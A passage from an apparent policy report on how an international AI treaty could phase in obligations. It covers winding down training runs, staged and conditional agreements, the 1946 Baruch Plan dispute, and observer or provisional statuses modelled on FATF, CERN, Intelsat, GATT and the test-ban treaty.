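The MIRI draft's 120-day period for chips is still the closest thing to a transition term, and it has no equivalent for training. A negotiator who wanted an AI version of Article 4 would have to write most of it from scratch.

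### Winding down an AI project

None of these proposals explains how a company would close a forbidden project, so most of the steps must be inferred from how companies train models. The first step, stopping the training run, is technically easy. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model in its current state, so that frequent chip failures don't force the company to start again. Engineers can stop at the next checkpoint, probably within hours. A longer grace period for the run would therefore be a political or financial concession, for example to a company that has already spent most of the budget.

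If negotiators make that concession, they should probably limit it by computation as well as by date. In a 90-day grace period, a company with 100,000 H100s could still perform several hundred times as much computation as the MIRI draft's cap allows, and more if it added chips. A fixed FLOP allowance for each declared run would remove the advantage of adding chips, and inspectors could check the amount used against the company's logs and electricity consumption.

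The company would then have to deal with the partly trained weights, the numbers that make up the model. An unfinished model may already be useful, and anyone with a saved copy can resume training later. The nuclear treaty has a similar problem with the word "destroy". The United States considers a warhead gone once workers have separated its nuclear core from the explosives, and in 2014 it had more than 14,000 of these cores in storage. Kütt and Mian rejected that definition because the parts could quickly become weapons again. They would count a weapon as destroyed only when its main components could not be used in another weapon without substantial further work.

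A company that halted a training run but saved a checkpoint would fail their test. Deleting every copy would pass it, but inspectors could not be sure the company had found them all. The company could instead encrypt the checkpoint and split the key with the agency, so that neither could open it alone, but this would also fail if someone had kept a second copy. A rule letting the company keep the model, as the MIRI draft does for old models, would be easier to apply but would encourage the company to keep training until the deadline.

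The main difficulty in moving the chips is finding space and electricity for them. Under the MIRI draft, only the smaller clusters would have to move. A thousand H100s and their servers fit into a few lorries, but they need more than a megawatt of power when they arrive. Inspectors would have to count the chips before and after the move and seal them for the journey. The 120-day limit seems feasible if the shared facilities already exist, but optimistic if someone still has to build them.

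After the closure, customers could keep using existing models if the agreement allowed it, but those who had paid for access to the next model would not get it. Many legal systems excuse a company from a contract that a new law makes illegal, but this does not settle who bears the loss. An AI company may owe a data-centre owner years of rent for chips it can no longer use for training, though some owners could rent the chips out for permitted work. The agreement should protect only contracts signed before a set date. Otherwise companies could sign new ones to gain more time.

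Whether a government must pay compensation would depend on its own law and on any investment treaties that protect foreign owners. The inducements that Scher and colleagues suggest for owners who bring in their chips do not extend to unfinished training runs. It would make sense for compensation to cover money already spent but not the profits the company had hoped for. Payments could also shrink each month to reward early closure. Compensation needs a cut-off date too, because generous terms could encourage companies to start projects in order to be paid for stopping them. *A Narrow Path* has a harsher proposal, under which regulators could, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets, though as a punishment and not as a way to wind down lawful work.

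Staff may be the hardest thing to control. A few hundred people know how to run the largest training projects, and a country outside the agreement could hire them. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. An AI agency could offer something similar, and it would need people with these skills to inspect data centres and test models. It could hardly match the salaries at leading AI companies, so some of these people would probably still leave.

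### A forbidden project that is legal for now

The strongest objection to this approach is that a declared project continues legally until the compliance date. A company that would have faced sanctions outside the agreement can carry on inside it, with the other members' consent. Its competitors in countries that have already stopped such projects will object, and their governments may ask for exemptions too.

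The nuclear treaty limits this problem in a way that an AI clause could copy. A state that joins with its warheads can keep them for up to ten years, but it must take them off alert immediately and, as Kütt and Mian read the treaty, stop assembling and modernising them, so its arsenal can only shrink. If a state could continue a training run for a year after joining, however, the model would keep getting more capable until the deadline. A faithful AI version of Article 4 would halt all training above the cap on the day a state joined, and allow extra time only for tasks such as moving chips, settling contracts and dealing with the weights.

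That version would be much safer but less attractive to the half-convinced government, whose companies mainly want to finish their training runs. If the government refuses those terms, the other members have to compare a declared run with the same run outside the agreement. The usual reply to the objection is that members can at least monitor a declared run. Inspectors could see how many chips it uses and how much computation it has consumed, and they could test the model at each checkpoint. If the run were outside the agreement, members would have to rely on intelligence and whatever the company chose to publish.

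A declaration also makes cheating easier to prove. Kütt and Mian point out that any warhead found later that was not in a state's records would be a treaty violation. The same would be true of a training run that a new member left off its list. A government could still use a declared project to hide another, for instance by running a second model on the same chips, so inspectors would have to check that the declared run accounted for all the computation in the building.

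Inspection alone does not make a project safe, because inspectors might see a sudden danger during training too late, and they would still need the power to act on a gradual one. The entry terms could provide that power by ending a project's permission at once if its model failed an agreed safety test, even before the closing date the state had negotiated. Other governments would have good reason to keep out a state that refused even this condition, since it would be asking them to tolerate the training run however dangerous it turned out to be.

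## The case for light duties first, tightened for everyone

An agreement that gives one member extra time must let that member continue work the others have stopped. Negotiators could avoid this by starting with duties that nearly every state can meet immediately, such as reporting large training runs, and later adding heavier ones for all members on the same day. No member would need an exemption, and no government would have to stop before its rival did. But dangerous training would stay legal for everyone in the early years, so the approach is safe only if the duties get heavier soon enough.

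### MIRI's six stages

The fullest sequence of this kind is in an appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues. It has six undated stages and begins with the United States and China.

In the first stage, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Both governments start tracking chips, publish limited figures, pay for research on verification and sound out other countries.

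In the second stage, the two governments begin exchanging confidential annual accounts of their most consequential AI systems. The accounts cover the systems' purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and size of the data centres, but not the models' weights or algorithms. Each side also gives notice before any training run or release above an agreed size. Other countries can use standard forms to volunteer simpler information, such as how many large data centres they have.

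The third stage is for negotiating the training cap and the rules on chips and research, while the two governments test ways of verifying what chips are doing. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth stage uses the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely and how society would cope with it. In the sixth, the world puts the answers into practice.

No company has to stop a training run in the first three stages, so they are easy to join but do little to reduce the danger directly. They are useful mainly as preparation. By the time the cap took effect, each government would already have a list of the other's main data centres, and the inspectors would have tried out their methods. Scher and colleagues can favour a gradual approach and still demand compliance within days or months of the agreement entering into force, because the slow work comes before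 then.

A country that first joined in the fourth stage would have missed the preparation and would face the whole agreement at once, as it would under strict entry.

It is not obvious how firmly the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, supports this sequence, but it probably recommends moving in stages without being attached to these particular six. The appendix calls the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The main text, however, describes staging as something "we propose in this paper", because governments could take the less demanding steps now while the will for a full agreement is missing. In a post, the team also mentions "our recommended rollout phases" and predicts that they would build trust and bring in more countries.

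More seriously, the appendix does not oblige the two governments to go from the third stage to the fourth, so they could exchange lists of data centres for ten years without agreeing on a cap. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 would fit into the first two stages and could easily stay there.

### A general treaty followed by protocols

The framework convention is international lawyers' standard form for agreements that start with light duties. It sets out shared aims and general duties, and leaves the detailed rules to later treaties called protocols. The UN's climate convention is the best-known example.

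*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a framework convention for AI. Members would commit to sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making the largest decisions about it jointly. The convention would create little more at first than a regular conference of the members, so that it could be signed quickly. The paper lists nine possible protocols and proposes starting with one on public safety, because the harm could be catastrophic, might be only a few years away, and is something all governments want to avoid.

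The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Those with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Developers and users of systems with manageable risk would need a licence under shared standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth until adequate safeguards existed. Where scientists disagreed about a system's risk, regulators would rely on the more cautious estimates. The rules would thus tighten as AI became more dangerous, without a new round of negotiation. A company whose next model fell into the third tier would presumably have to give up the project or hand it to the laboratory, but the paper has no procedure or timetable for this.

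Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a World AI Cooperation Organization with a similar design in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang's model is the IAEA, whose statute took years to conclude and whose members often deadlock because their interests differ so much. A framework convention with protocols would let obligations grow "incrementally as consensus permits". Specialised bodies, such as one for testing frontier models, could each have their own protocol and voting rules. The weakness of this design is that relying on consensus allows the most reluctant member to set the pace.

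Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, weigh the form's advantages against its record. They fear that two rival regimes could emerge without a common framework. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety while avoiding limits that would cost them their lead, and China might bring together countries that felt excluded. Both groups could probably sign a vague convention. A hurried, detailed treaty could also lock in bad rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend.

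The record of adding stricter duties later is discouraging. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention entered into force ten and 21 years after it did. The ozone treaties are the exception, since the Montreal Protocol followed the convention in less than three years. The 11-year wait for Kyoto is longer than the whole history of OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018.

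These delays may come from disagreement among governments rather than from the form itself. Governments tend to choose a framework convention when they can't agree on anything firmer, and the same disagreement then delays the protocols. A single detailed treaty on greenhouse gases might have taken just as long, or failed. Still, the record gives reason to doubt that a general treaty will soon become a strict one.

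Villalobos and Maas therefore want a hybrid. The convention would set precise, binding rules wherever states already agree, possibly including a ban on some highly advanced systems, and would create an institution able to verify compliance immediately. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. This would at least put the hard subjects on the agenda, though governments could still fail to agree, even with a deadline.

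The one binding international treaty on AI began with very light duties and would hardly affect a large training run. The Council of Europe opened its framework convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024 after about two years of talks, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and countries outside Europe can join. Villalobos and Maas find that most of its duties repeat existing law, and that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed.

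### Who decides when the duties grow

A protocol normally binds only the states that ratify it. A country could therefore join an AI framework convention and take part in its conferences without ratifying the protocol that contains the training cap. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that the safety protocol would at first bind only a core group. They would extend it to every country eventually, but they do not explain how the last few would be brought in.

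At the other extreme, the MIRI draft lets its two-country Executive Council make amendments that bind every member. The Technical Body can also change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, such a change lasts thirty days unless the council objects. The related treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website gives its agency's director-general much the same power.

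Rules like these would let an agency keep up with the technology, but they make light early duties less attractive, because a government that joined would be accepting whatever the council later decided. Leaving would also be hard. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give a year's notice and, during that year, remove or disable its covered chip clusters. A cautious government might prefer a strict cap known in advance to a mild one that two other countries could later tighten.

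A middle course would be to write the later duties into the original treaty and leave only their starting dates open. Members would then know the heaviest duties they could face. But a cap drafted in 2026 might no longer be right when it took effect.

### A pause that depends on the evidence

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose in their review, leaves open whether development will ever have to stop. A developer would have to let government AI safety institutes examine any model above a compute threshold at intervals during training. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and risk management. Development could continue as long as the institutes were convinced the risk was acceptable. If they found it unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure development paused.

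This approach appeals to hesitant governments because they give up nothing until there is a reason to. Companies also have no fixed date to race towards, although they may try to finish a model before the next examination. The treaty does not exempt an international laboratory, so the same test applies to everyone. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set and revise the threshold.

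Much then depends on the examinations, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing AI models is an immature science. Small changes in a test's wording can greatly change the result, and no one can foresee every way in which a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes had to be literally convinced that a model was safe, they might have to pause nearly every large model, but if they settled for finding no clear sign of danger, they could let a dangerous one through.

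The institutes would also have to trust one another. An institute may be able to examine a model closely only in its own country, where its staff have security clearance. China would have to accept an American verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Each government would be judging its own most valuable companies, and could be tempted to find the risk acceptable.

Scher and colleagues object to any wait for evidence, since nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They want governments to stop development before a dangerous model exists, because controlling how people run one would take much more intrusive inspection. Chips also continue to spread during the wait, and governments may start building secret data centres. Regular tests during training would answer part of this objection if abilities emerged gradually, but would help little if a model became dangerous between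 two tests or if its makers found the danger only after releasing it.

### The quarrel over stages in 1946

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted, at least in public, that nuclear weapons should be abolished. They disagreed about how to phase in international control of atomic energy, and in particular about which steps had to come first.

The American proposal began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written by a State Department committee and advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs, while countries kept the safer work, so any unauthorised mine or plant would itself be a warning. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, the plan relied more on openness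 and cooperation than on immediate punishment. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. The committee set no date for ending bomb production, and wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop production when the authority began work.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher by adding punishments for violators and insisting that no country could use its UN veto to escape them. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister, quotes the part of Baruch's speech that set out the order of steps. Once a control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place, bomb-making would stop, countries would dispose of existing bombs, and the authority would receive full technical information. Baruch (1946) explained in *The Baruch Plan* that a country giving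 up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it".

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. His draft treaty would ban the making and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. It included no international inspections, and governments would discuss methods of control separately.

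Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs, and a body with an American-leaning majority would probably judge when controls were working. A recent post, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would give up its bombs with no way to check for a secret Soviet project, which did exist and started its first reactor on 25 December 1946.

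The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan six days later, with the Soviet Union abstaining. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes the abstention to the veto issue and the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe. It would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, and it went on building more. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and a control treaty take effect together. The Western governments objected that a ban could begin at once but an inspection system would take years to build. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

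The order of the stages alone does not explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. A better sequence might only have revealed their position sooner.

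Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies, with AI in mind. They found that secrecy did harm, that technical experts needed political skill to have influence, and that governments mostly improvised without a grand strategy. They also found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support may be fragile or cynical. This suggests that wide support for a light first stage of an AI agreement is poor evidence that governments will accept the later stages.

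An AI agreement would face a milder form of the 1946 problem. The country with the best models will want to see verification working before it stops, and the country behind will suspect it of using the delay to extend its lead. But the United States and China both have large models and could halt their biggest training runs on the same day, whereas in 1946 only one side had bombs to give up. MIRI's third stage also deals with the Western objection of 1948, because inspectors would have tested their methods before the ban began. Both countries would continue training without a limit during those tests.

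### A few committed states or nearly everyone

Political scientists have asked more generally whether an agreement should begin broad and shallow. The best-known argument against starting this way is *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. They used a formal model to argue that a small group of committed states that later admits others one by one will often reach deeper cooperation than a group that admits everyone at the start.

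In the model, states want different amounts of cooperation, and all members follow one common policy. Suppose nine countries each prefer a different level of strictness for an AI rule, from one to nine, and members choose the rule by majority vote. If all nine join at once, the middle country decides the vote and the rule is set at five. If only the three strictest countries start the agreement, they choose eight. They can then admit the others in order, starting with the one that prefers six.

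The rule will stay at eight only if two further conditions hold. First, newcomers must not be able to vote it back down, as they could if loosening it took only a simple majority. If loosening required unanimity, the founders could keep the rule at eight however many countries joined. Second, the less willing countries must gain enough from membership, for instance through access to chips, to accept a rule much stricter than they would like, or the group will stay small.

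According to this argument, MIRI's first stages and the framework convention are both mistaken because they let reluctant governments join before the hard rules exist, which gives those governments a chance to weaken the rules.

Those who prefer early breadth reply that countries resent rules they had no part in writing. Villalobos and Maas point to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe negotiated and opened for signature in 2001. Brazil stayed out until 2022, and India had still not joined when Villalobos and Maas wrote, partly because neither country had taken part in the negotiations. China would probably react the same way to an AI agency that Western governments had designed without it. Supporters of breadth also hope that governments will come to want more cooperation as they share information and get used to working together. The model allows for little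 change of that kind, and the slow progress of the climate treaties is only modest evidence for it.

The usual order of admission, with the most willing states first, is also hard to apply to AI. The governments that signed the September 2026 call are among the most willing, but a strict agreement among them would cover few of the training runs that matter. MIRI's proposal starts with the two countries that have the most AI development to stop, although neither is especially committed. Like the 1998 model, it begins with a small group, but it chooses the founders for their power.

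Michael Gilligan challenged the model's central assumption in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). He argued that if members can adopt different levels of the same policy, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken what the others do, and the conflict between breadth and depth can disappear. An AI agency could let members differ in their budget contributions or in how much they disclose. Letting them differ on the training cap would be much riskier, because a looser cap in one country would attract the largest training runs from all the others.

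## Observer, associate and provisional status

A government that cannot yet accept the training cap could have a recognised status outside the agency instead of joining under a looser cap. It might attend meetings, get help with its laws or let inspectors visit. The cap would stay the same for every member, and only governments that kept to it could vote on it. Supporters point out that a state with no such status owes the agency no information and may never set up an office that could receive inspectors. Opponents reply that a comfortable status outside the agency removes the reason to join.

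A state that takes part without full membership is usually an observer, an associate or a provisional member. An associate accepts a few duties in return for a few benefits. A provisional member already acts as a member, although its own ratification or the treaty itself is incomplete. The table shows how an AI agency might arrange these statuses.

| Status | What the state gets | What it owes | What moves it on |
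|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | A seat, usually a voice, and the papers that go to every delegation | Very little, though the agency may ask for a written promise to work towards membership | An application, then an evaluation of its laws |
| Associate | Help in building a regulator, and some access to chips | Part of the budget and a few duties, such as declaring its largest data centres | A review on a fixed date |
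| Provisional member | Most of a member's rights, sometimes including a vote | The members' duties, or the ones it has agreed to apply | Ratification at home, or the treaty's entry into force |

The AI proposals do not cover most of the categories in this table. Christoph's plan for an international AI governance organisation is one of the few that mention observers. The two intergovernmental AI agreements that countries have signed are more informative, although neither contains a training cap.

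### Founding members in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but for a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African states and 12 Asian states. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 9 November, a ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members, the state news agency Xinhua reported (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

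According to the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), a country became a founding member by signing. Signing does not yet bind the country to the agreement, which enters into force after three ratifications, as Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains in going through its articles. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026), and the spokesman described China as the first country to ratify. Until two others ratified, founding membership was in effect a provisional status, carrying only the title and a signatory's weak duty not to defeat the agreement's purpose.

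Full membership would require little more. Any state may apply, and the organisation's Council approves applications, but Magliveras finds no criteria or requirements for admission. Members pay an annual contribution on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union and must give at least a year's notice before leaving. The organisation matches supply and demand for AI among its members, helps countries build expertise, and coordinates standards and strategies, all for civilian AI. A government could therefore join without stopping any training runs or admitting inspectors. Magliveras does not mention observers. The Council could presumably admit some under its rules of procedure, but few governments would want observer status when they could join so easily.

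In a stricter agency, most of these states would probably count as associates. The difference is that here they will have votes. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day adopt binding principles without negotiating a new treaty, and governments that entered without conditions would then decide what the conditions should be. The Council looks for consensus first and otherwise needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with two-thirds of all members as a quorum. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 could carry a decision. If only three had ratified, two could do so. (Magliveras warns that a single vote might then be enough, which seems right only if the other member present abstained.)

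### Observers at the drafting of the European convention

The Council of Europe involved outsiders much earlier, by letting observer states from outside Europe take part in drafting its AI convention. GPPi found that the European Commission and the United States, which is not a Council of Europe member, dominated the discussions. An observer's influence evidently depends more on its size than on its formal status. The United States, Israel, Canada and Japan have all signed the convention.

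The other governments made concessions in advance to secure this breadth. GPPi counts the exemptions for private companies and for national security among the key compromises of the negotiation. It expects them to weaken the convention, but says the compromises also made it easier for countries around the world to accept. In August 2026, according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. So a country could help to weaken the text and still not be bound by it.

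Non-European states that took part in drafting the convention may simply sign and ratify it. The preamble published by the Council of Europe (2024) also refers to extending cooperation to other states, but they face a longer process. According to guidance from the Council of Europe, the foreign minister of such a state normally writes to the Secretary General, and the secretariat then consults all the member states before the request goes on the agenda of the Committee of Ministers. The convention must also be in force by then, and every existing party must agree to the invitation. China, which did not take part in the negotiations, would have to join this way.

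An AI agency could use the same distinction to encourage governments to attend the negotiations. Those that attended would have, say, three years to join on the standard terms, and those that stayed away would need the members' approval to join. A government might attend mainly to weaken the rules. To limit this risk, the negotiators could let observers comment on the rules for declarations and inspections but not block agreement on the cap.

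### Duties without a vote, and inspections without membership

The MIRI draft gives most of its members an observer's role in the largest decisions. Its two-country Executive Council can invite other parties to join its debates but decides alone. A country such as Kenya or Chile would have to obey the cap, register its chips and admit inspectors, but could speak in the council only by invitation. It would have far more obligations than the United States had as an observer in the Council of Europe's negotiations, and much less influence.

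This may be reasonable for an agency that has to react within days, since two governments can agree faster than a hundred. But it makes the draft less useful to anyone who hopes that observer or associate status will encourage countries to join. An observer normally gains a vote when it becomes a member. Under the MIRI draft, it would instead gain access to chips and some protection from a dangerous rival, and would have to decide whether those benefits were enough to justify joining.

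Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspectors without becoming a member, much as it does with the IAEA. Unlike the other halfway statuses, this one would be permanent. The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1970, then lost China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971. An agreement that December between Taipei, Washington and the IAEA allowed inspections to continue, and they have gone on for more than half a century while Taiwan's status has remained in dispute. A similar arrangement is probably the most valuable halfway status for an agency concerned with chips.

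The nuclear arrangement did not, however, stop Taiwan from working towards a bomb in secret during the 1970s and 1980s, while inspectors were visiting. The United States forced Taiwan to close the programme in 1988, after the deputy director of its nuclear research institute fled to the US with evidence. Inspection without membership worked in the end because Taiwan depended on Washington for its security. The same dependence might make it work for AI, but China would be a founder of the AI agreement and might want Chinese inspectors in the factories, which Taipei would almost certainly refuse. Inspectors from other countries could avoid this problem if Beijing trusted their reports.

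### From observer to member in the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues take as a model, has a set path from observer to member. A minister first commits the country in writing to the Task Force's standards and to an outside evaluation. The country may then attend plenary meetings and working groups as an observer. The evaluation must begin within three years, and assessors check whether the required laws exist and are enforced. If the results are poor, the country can still join by committing to an action plan.

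China became an observer early in 2005 and a member in June 2007. India became an observer in 2006 and a member in June 2010, when it presented an action plan for the gaps the assessors had found. Neither country fully met the standards when it joined. The Task Force kept China under regular follow-up until February 2012 and India until June 2013, so each had been a member for at least three years before the other members were satisfied. Indonesia took longer to move from observer to member, from 2018 to 2023.

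The evaluation gave the observer a date to prepare for, and it gave ministries that wanted reform an argument to use against ministries that did not. The Task Force also wanted China and India to join, because its standards on money laundering would have little effect if very large economies ignored them. Since both sides wanted membership, it is hard to tell how much observer status added. The Task Force chooses its observers, and it may choose countries that would have joined anyway.

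Three years is a long time for an AI agency to wait for an evaluation. By the MIRI draft's figures, a country with 10,000 H100s could complete more than 450 training runs at the cap in that time, or a single run more than 450 times as large. An observer with few chips could safely follow the Task Force's timetable, but one with frontier developers would need to accept some duty from its first day, such as giving notice of every run above the cap and letting inspectors watch it.

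At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, a country on its way to membership can become an associate. It must pay part of a member's subscription, its companies may bid for some of the laboratory's contracts, and it attends the governing council without a vote. The council is supposed to decide on full membership within five years. Serbia took from 2012 to 2019 to move from associate to member, and Slovenia took from 2017 to 2025. Both took longer than five years, although CERN requires little more than money and neither country had to close anything down.

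### Interim terms at Intelsat and in world trade

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began as a provisional organisation. In 1964 only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. European governments needed American rockets and technology but did not want a permanent American monopoly. The agreements that opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 were therefore interim. Each member bought a share of the system and voted in proportion to that share. Comsat, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, began with about 61% and managed the system.

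The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and set 1 January 1970 as the target for putting them into effect. A conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. The permanent agreements entered into force on 12 February 1973, three years late. They limited any one member's voting share to 40% and created an assembly in which each government had one vote. The satellites had been working since 1965, so service did not have to wait for the permanent agreements.

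The interim agreement set a date for finishing the permanent agreements, and the members had other reasons to finish them. The Europeans had a strong reason to replace the interim terms, which left the Americans with a majority. The United States wanted the network to be truly global and needed the other members' money and telephone traffic. A few reluctant governments could not hold up the rest, because the permanent agreements could take effect once two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the investment, had accepted them. The Soviet Union never joined the interim system and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

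The Intelsat precedent suits OpenAI's idea of an American-led body better than a strict cap. China might accept a temporary American majority if the agreement named the year in which the votes would change. It might equally back a rival organisation, as the Soviet Union did, and the Shanghai organisation already exists and could fill that role. Intelsat also offered a service that every member wanted to use, whereas an agency that stops training runs would have to offer something else, most likely chips or safe access to other countries' models.

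Provisional arrangements can last for decades when their terms are comfortable, as they did under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Governments applied the agreement provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced the arrangement in 1995, and could keep older laws that conflicted with much of it. The agreement also allowed individual countries to accede provisionally. Switzerland did so in 1958 and became a full party in 1966, while Tunisia did so in 1959 and became a full party only in 1990. A provisional party already had most of the trade benefits, and the other parties kept extending the arrangement.

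Tariffs fell a great deal during those decades, so permanent provisional status is not always a failure. It was tolerable because an old trade law that stayed in force only reduced other countries' exports, whereas an old exemption from a training cap could do them much more harm.

### A monitoring network without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and that November its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to get the monitoring ready. The commission is still a preparatory body thirty years later because the treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it. In 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North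 Korea had not signed.

The commission has nevertheless built most of what the treaty calls for. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities around the world now work. The network monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, and sends its data to every signatory. Signatories pay for the commission and host its stations, though some have been slow to do so. The first station in China was certified at the end of 2016, twenty years after China signed.

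The test-ban treaty's prohibition on nuclear tests is not yet in force for any state. Nor is it being applied provisionally under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, as Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 before that treaty formally bound it. Signatories of the test-ban treaty do have a duty not to defeat its purpose, and most nuclear powers have separately promised not to test. The treaty's preparatory commission therefore monitors a ban that is not yet binding, which is much safer than having a binding ban that nobody can verify. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test.

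A seismic station can detect an explosion and roughly locate it, but inspectors have no right to visit the site until the treaty enters into force. The same limit would be a bigger problem for an AI commission. It could compile a fairly good list of large data centres from chip sales records, satellite images and figures for electricity use. But to find out whether the chips in a building were training a new model or running an old one, it would usually have to send someone inside or connect equipment there. A preparatory body for AI should therefore ask its signatories to allow trial inspections from the beginning, even if it can't compel them.

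The commission may have made the treaty somewhat less urgent today, because the United States and China get the data without accepting the ban. But this cannot explain the most damaging refusal, the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999, when the network had hardly begun to operate. Senators who voted against it doubted that anyone could verify a ban and worried about keeping old warheads reliable without tests. Improvements to the network have since resolved much of the doubt about verification, but the Senate has not voted again.

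### When a halfway seat leads on

Provisional participation may lead to full membership because officials who attend meetings for a few years learn the rules, get to know their counterparts and build an office at home that has an interest in joining. The agency also learns about them. There is modest evidence for this. Chinese and Indian regulators prepared for their evaluations, and the test-ban commission has trained specialists in countries that would otherwise have had none. But the United States has been active in the commission since 1996 and still has not ratified the treaty.

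In the case of AI, opponents of observer status worry that an observer at technical meetings may learn how inspectors find hidden clusters and use this to hide its own. It could also tell its public and foreign investors that it takes part in international control of AI while its companies train whatever they like. An agency can reduce the first risk by keeping its detection methods and the locations of data centres from observers. The second is harder to prevent, but the agency could publish what each observer has and has not agreed to do.

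Benefits seem to matter more than habits in whether states move beyond provisional arrangements. Tunisia had most of what it wanted from the trade agreement as a provisional party, and stayed one for three decades. The Europeans in Intelsat had satellites but fewer votes than they wanted, and pressed for a change from the start. If an AI agency sold chips freely to observers, it would lose its best inducement to join. It could instead offer observers advice and training, and reserve large chip purchases for members and for associates that accept inspection.

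A deadline helps, provided that it triggers some action. The Task Force's assessors visited and wrote a report, and Intelsat's members had to hold a conference. CERN missed its five-year deadline, but its council had to make a decision and eventually did. An AI agency could let observer status lapse after two years unless the country applied to join and accepted an evaluation, although members would be tempted to renew a powerful country's status to keep it involved.

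Most importantly, the countries that moved on from observer or provisional status did not have to wait for every other country to act. India needed a satisfactory evaluation and the members' agreement, but no third country had to change its laws first. By contrast, more than 170 states have ratified the test-ban treaty, but it cannot enter into force until nine others do. Drafters of an AI treaty would be strongly tempted to repeat this mistake. A cap without the United States and China would achieve so little that the drafters might well make both countries' ratification a condition of entry into force.

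The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was to enter into force only when every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers had given certain guarantees. But a government could waive these conditions for itself when it ratified. Mexico and most of its neighbours did so and were soon bound, while Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not do so until 1994. An AI treaty with such a clause could start inspections in willing countries without waiting for the United States and China. Most of those countries have no training runs near the cap, so they would give up little by joining first.

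## Whether deadlines slip: the destruction of chemical weapons

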